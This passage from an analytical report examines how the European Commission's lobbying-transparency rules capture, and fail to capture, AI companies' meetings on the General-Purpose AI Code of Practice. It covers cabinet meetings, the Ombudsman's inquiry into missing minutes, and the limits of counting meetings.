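One exemption covers submissions in response to "direct and specific requests" from the Commission for "factual information, data or expertise". A workshop on a draft text invites companies to provide expertise, such as how they test a model, but also to state positions, such as objections to a draft measure. The other exemption covers administrative procedures established by EU law. The AI Act provides for codes of practice, so a lawyer could argue that drafting one is such a procedure. That seems too broad, because it would also exempt much of the consultation on implementing EU law, which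 the definition of a meeting expressly includes.

A workshop was therefore probably a meeting under the current rules, but it would be on Viola's list only if he held it. If a head of unit held it in 2025, it should be listed under that person's name. In 2024, heads of unit did not have to publish their meetings. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to see the final Code at a meeting on 2 July 2025. By the same reasoning, some manager should have listed that meeting, but not necessarily Viola.

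The independent experts who wrote the Code are not Commission managers, so the Decision does not apply to them. One of them, Alexander Peukert, published his contacts anyway. He co-chaired the group responsible for the copyright rules. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries between November 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI discussed the second draft with him in January and the third in April. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also discussed the second draft with him. Microsoft's call was on 7 February 2025, in a period when the company had no published meeting with Viola. For a company that wanted different copyright wording, Peukert was probably a more useful contact than Viola.

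Companies and other participants also commented in writing. The researcher Mateus Carvalho asked DG CONNECT in December 2025 for papers on the drafting. According to his correspondence on AsktheEU, the department's papers include five sets of workshop minutes, nearly 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts and 427 submissions to a consultation held before drafting began. The department asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents.

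### Enforcement talks

The Decision probably requires managers to list some talks with model providers about compliance but not others, though this too is an inference from its wording. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the year before that as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. An informal meeting for that purpose concerns the implementation of legislation, so the manager who held it should have listed it.

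The exemption for administrative procedures probably applies once the AI Office opens a formal case. A separate exemption covers meetings at which a company makes submissions as a party to such a procedure. Both exemptions have good reasons behind them, since a company under investigation has a right to defend itself and may have to reveal trade secrets to do so. But because of them, the published lists may now omit some of the most important conversations between DG CONNECT and AI companies.

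Companies that signed the Code also have a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the office has committed to registering its meetings and publishing high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered copyright and the monitoring of models after release. These summaries are separate from Viola's list, so a reader who checks only his list could miss the forum.

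### Meetings with other officials

Companies can also lobby on the Code without meeting anyone in DG CONNECT. In late May 2025, when the final text was overdue, six of the largest companies affected (Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) met Werner Stengg, a member of Commissioner Virkkunen's cabinet. According to the published minutes, as reported in *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025), they jointly asked for the Code to be "as simple as possible", requested enough time to implement it after publication, and warned that it should not go beyond the AI Act. The meeting appears in the cabinet's record, not Viola's.

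Technology companies also lobby other Commissioners' teams. Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory requested documents on 17 meetings that technology companies and their associations had with the cabinet of Michael McGrath, the Commissioner for justice and consumer protection, between January and April 2025. Most of the meetings were about consumer and data protection, but three of the listed subjects mention AI. Microsoft took part in four of the meetings, all in March and April, compared with two published meetings with Viola in the whole period counted earlier.

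Before 2025, managers below Viola's level did not have to publish their meetings, so almost none of their contacts with lobbyists were visible to the public. Some of the 2022 OpenAI meetings known only from document requests may have been with these managers. In 2021, the European Parliament regretted that the new transparency arrangements covered only the most senior staff and called for them to include heads of unit and above, according to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures. The Commission took more than three years to make this change. Policy officers below head of unit, who often do the detailed drafting, still do not have to publish their meetings.

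### Meetings without minutes

Under the old rules, a listed meeting could still have no record of what was said. EUobserver's *Missing* reported in 2019 that the Commission had no written record of what Věra Jourová, then justice Commissioner, had discussed with several technology companies. Jourová said there should have been minutes.

In January 2024 a journalist complained to the Ombudsman about such gaps. The inquiry, case 204/2024/MIG, concerned the Commission generally, not Viola or DG CONNECT. The journalist had requested papers on more than 100 meetings and disputed the absence of minutes for 15 of them. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's record keeping in relation to meetings* sets out how the Commission accounted for those 15:

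| The Commission's explanation | Meetings |
|---|---|
| The meeting never took place | 2 |
| The journalist had already received the minutes | 3 |
| Staff found minutes while preparing the reply to the Ombudsman | 3 |
| Nobody wrote minutes afterwards | 7 |

In its written reply, the European Commission argued that no law required it to take minutes of every meeting. It cited a 2007 EU court judgment that the Council had not infringed the right of access to documents by failing to produce minutes on one agenda item. The Commission's Secretary-General had advised cabinets in 2021 to write concise minutes, but the Commission called this an internal recommendation. It said that the preparatory papers were a sufficient record of some of the seven meetings, and that at others lobbyists had merely presented positions already in other documents.

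The first of these explanations is weak because a briefing written before a meeting can record what officials expected to hear, but not what a lobbyist asked for or what an official promised. Still, the Ombudsman found it credible that the Commission held other records of the seven meetings. She closed the case on 20 November 2024 because "no further inquiries" were justified. Her team had inspected some of the files, and the journalist had not answered two invitations to comment on the Commission's reply.

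Three sets of minutes turned up during the inquiry that the Commission had missed when it handled both the original requests and the appeals. Two were for meetings between Volkswagen and the Director-General of a department other than Viola's. A reply that no minutes exist for one of Viola's meetings may therefore be wrong, even after an appeal.

Two weeks after the Ombudsman's decision, the Commission made publishing minutes compulsory from 2025. The available evidence on compliance concerns Commissioners and their cabinets, which follow a parallel decision. It suggests that they publish minutes but often put little in them. Hoedeman (2025), in *Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, found that the minutes of four meetings between business lobbyists and the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis were 21 to 39 words long. He asked for fuller notes in May 2025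 and was still waiting four months later.

The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group, described similar findings by the news outlet Follow the Money. The examples included a meeting between Vice-President Teresa Ribera and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and one with the consulting firm of Günther Oettinger, the first Commissioner Viola served under as head of DG CONNECT. More detailed confidential minutes existed for some meetings, but the Commission released them only on request and with heavy redactions.

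Minutes that short can hardly contain the "main points raised and positions expressed" that the rules require. The minutes of Stengg's meeting were more useful because they showed, within about a week, what the six companies wanted. Nobody appears to have published a similar check of Viola's minutes, so it is unclear which example they more closely resemble.

### The limits of counting

The Commission would count Stengg's meeting as one, while Integrity Watch EU would count it as six. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how often an official met lobbyists and the second measures how often organisations got access.

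Counts by subject are even less reliable. Without the Commission's old topic categories, researchers have to search for keywords. A search for "AI" would miss Meta's March 2025 meeting with McGrath's cabinet on "policy priorities", even if they discussed AI. Kergueno said his count of climate meetings could be far too low for the same reason. Keyword searches can also overcount, since a meeting on six topics counts as an AI meeting even if AI took up only five minutes.

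The most serious gap is that the Commission publishes no figures for the meeting requests that officials refuse, so readers can't tell whether a group had few meetings because officials refused it or because it rarely asked. Suppose companies ask Viola for 90 meetings and NGOs ask for 10, and he accepts half of each. His list would show 45 meetings with companies and five with NGOs. It would look the same if the NGOs had also asked for 90 and he had accepted only five, but he would then be heavily favouring companies. Readers also can't tell whether Viola sought out a company or agreed to its request.

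### Does access distort policy?

Watchdogs such as Kergueno argue that unequal access is harmful even if no single meeting changes a law, partly because officials who hear mostly from companies miss other people's input. In an opinion piece, Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU judged the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, so he knows the institution well. Companies can make such threats in public, as Meta did in February 2025, so a meeting list may capture little of this pressure.

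The case for frequent contact is also strong. The EU treaties require the Commission to maintain a dialogue with representative associations and civil society and to consult widely before it proposes laws. In the 2021 agreement on the Transparency Register, the EU institutions say that outside views and expertise improve their decisions. The need is greater for AI, because developers know things about their models that regulators cannot easily find out. The Commission also needed a Code that companies could follow, since it has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code.

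These arguments justify talking to companies, but not giving them access that others lack. The duty of dialogue applies equally to civil society, and the need for technical information justifies only meetings that provide it. The Stengg meeting is therefore hard to defend as a source of expertise. The requests Kroet reported were about paperwork, timing and legal scope, which are legitimate concerns but required no special knowledge of AI models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists five of the six companies as signatories, all except Meta. Their signatures could mean that the Commission listened to reasonable objections, or that it conceded too much to get them to sign.
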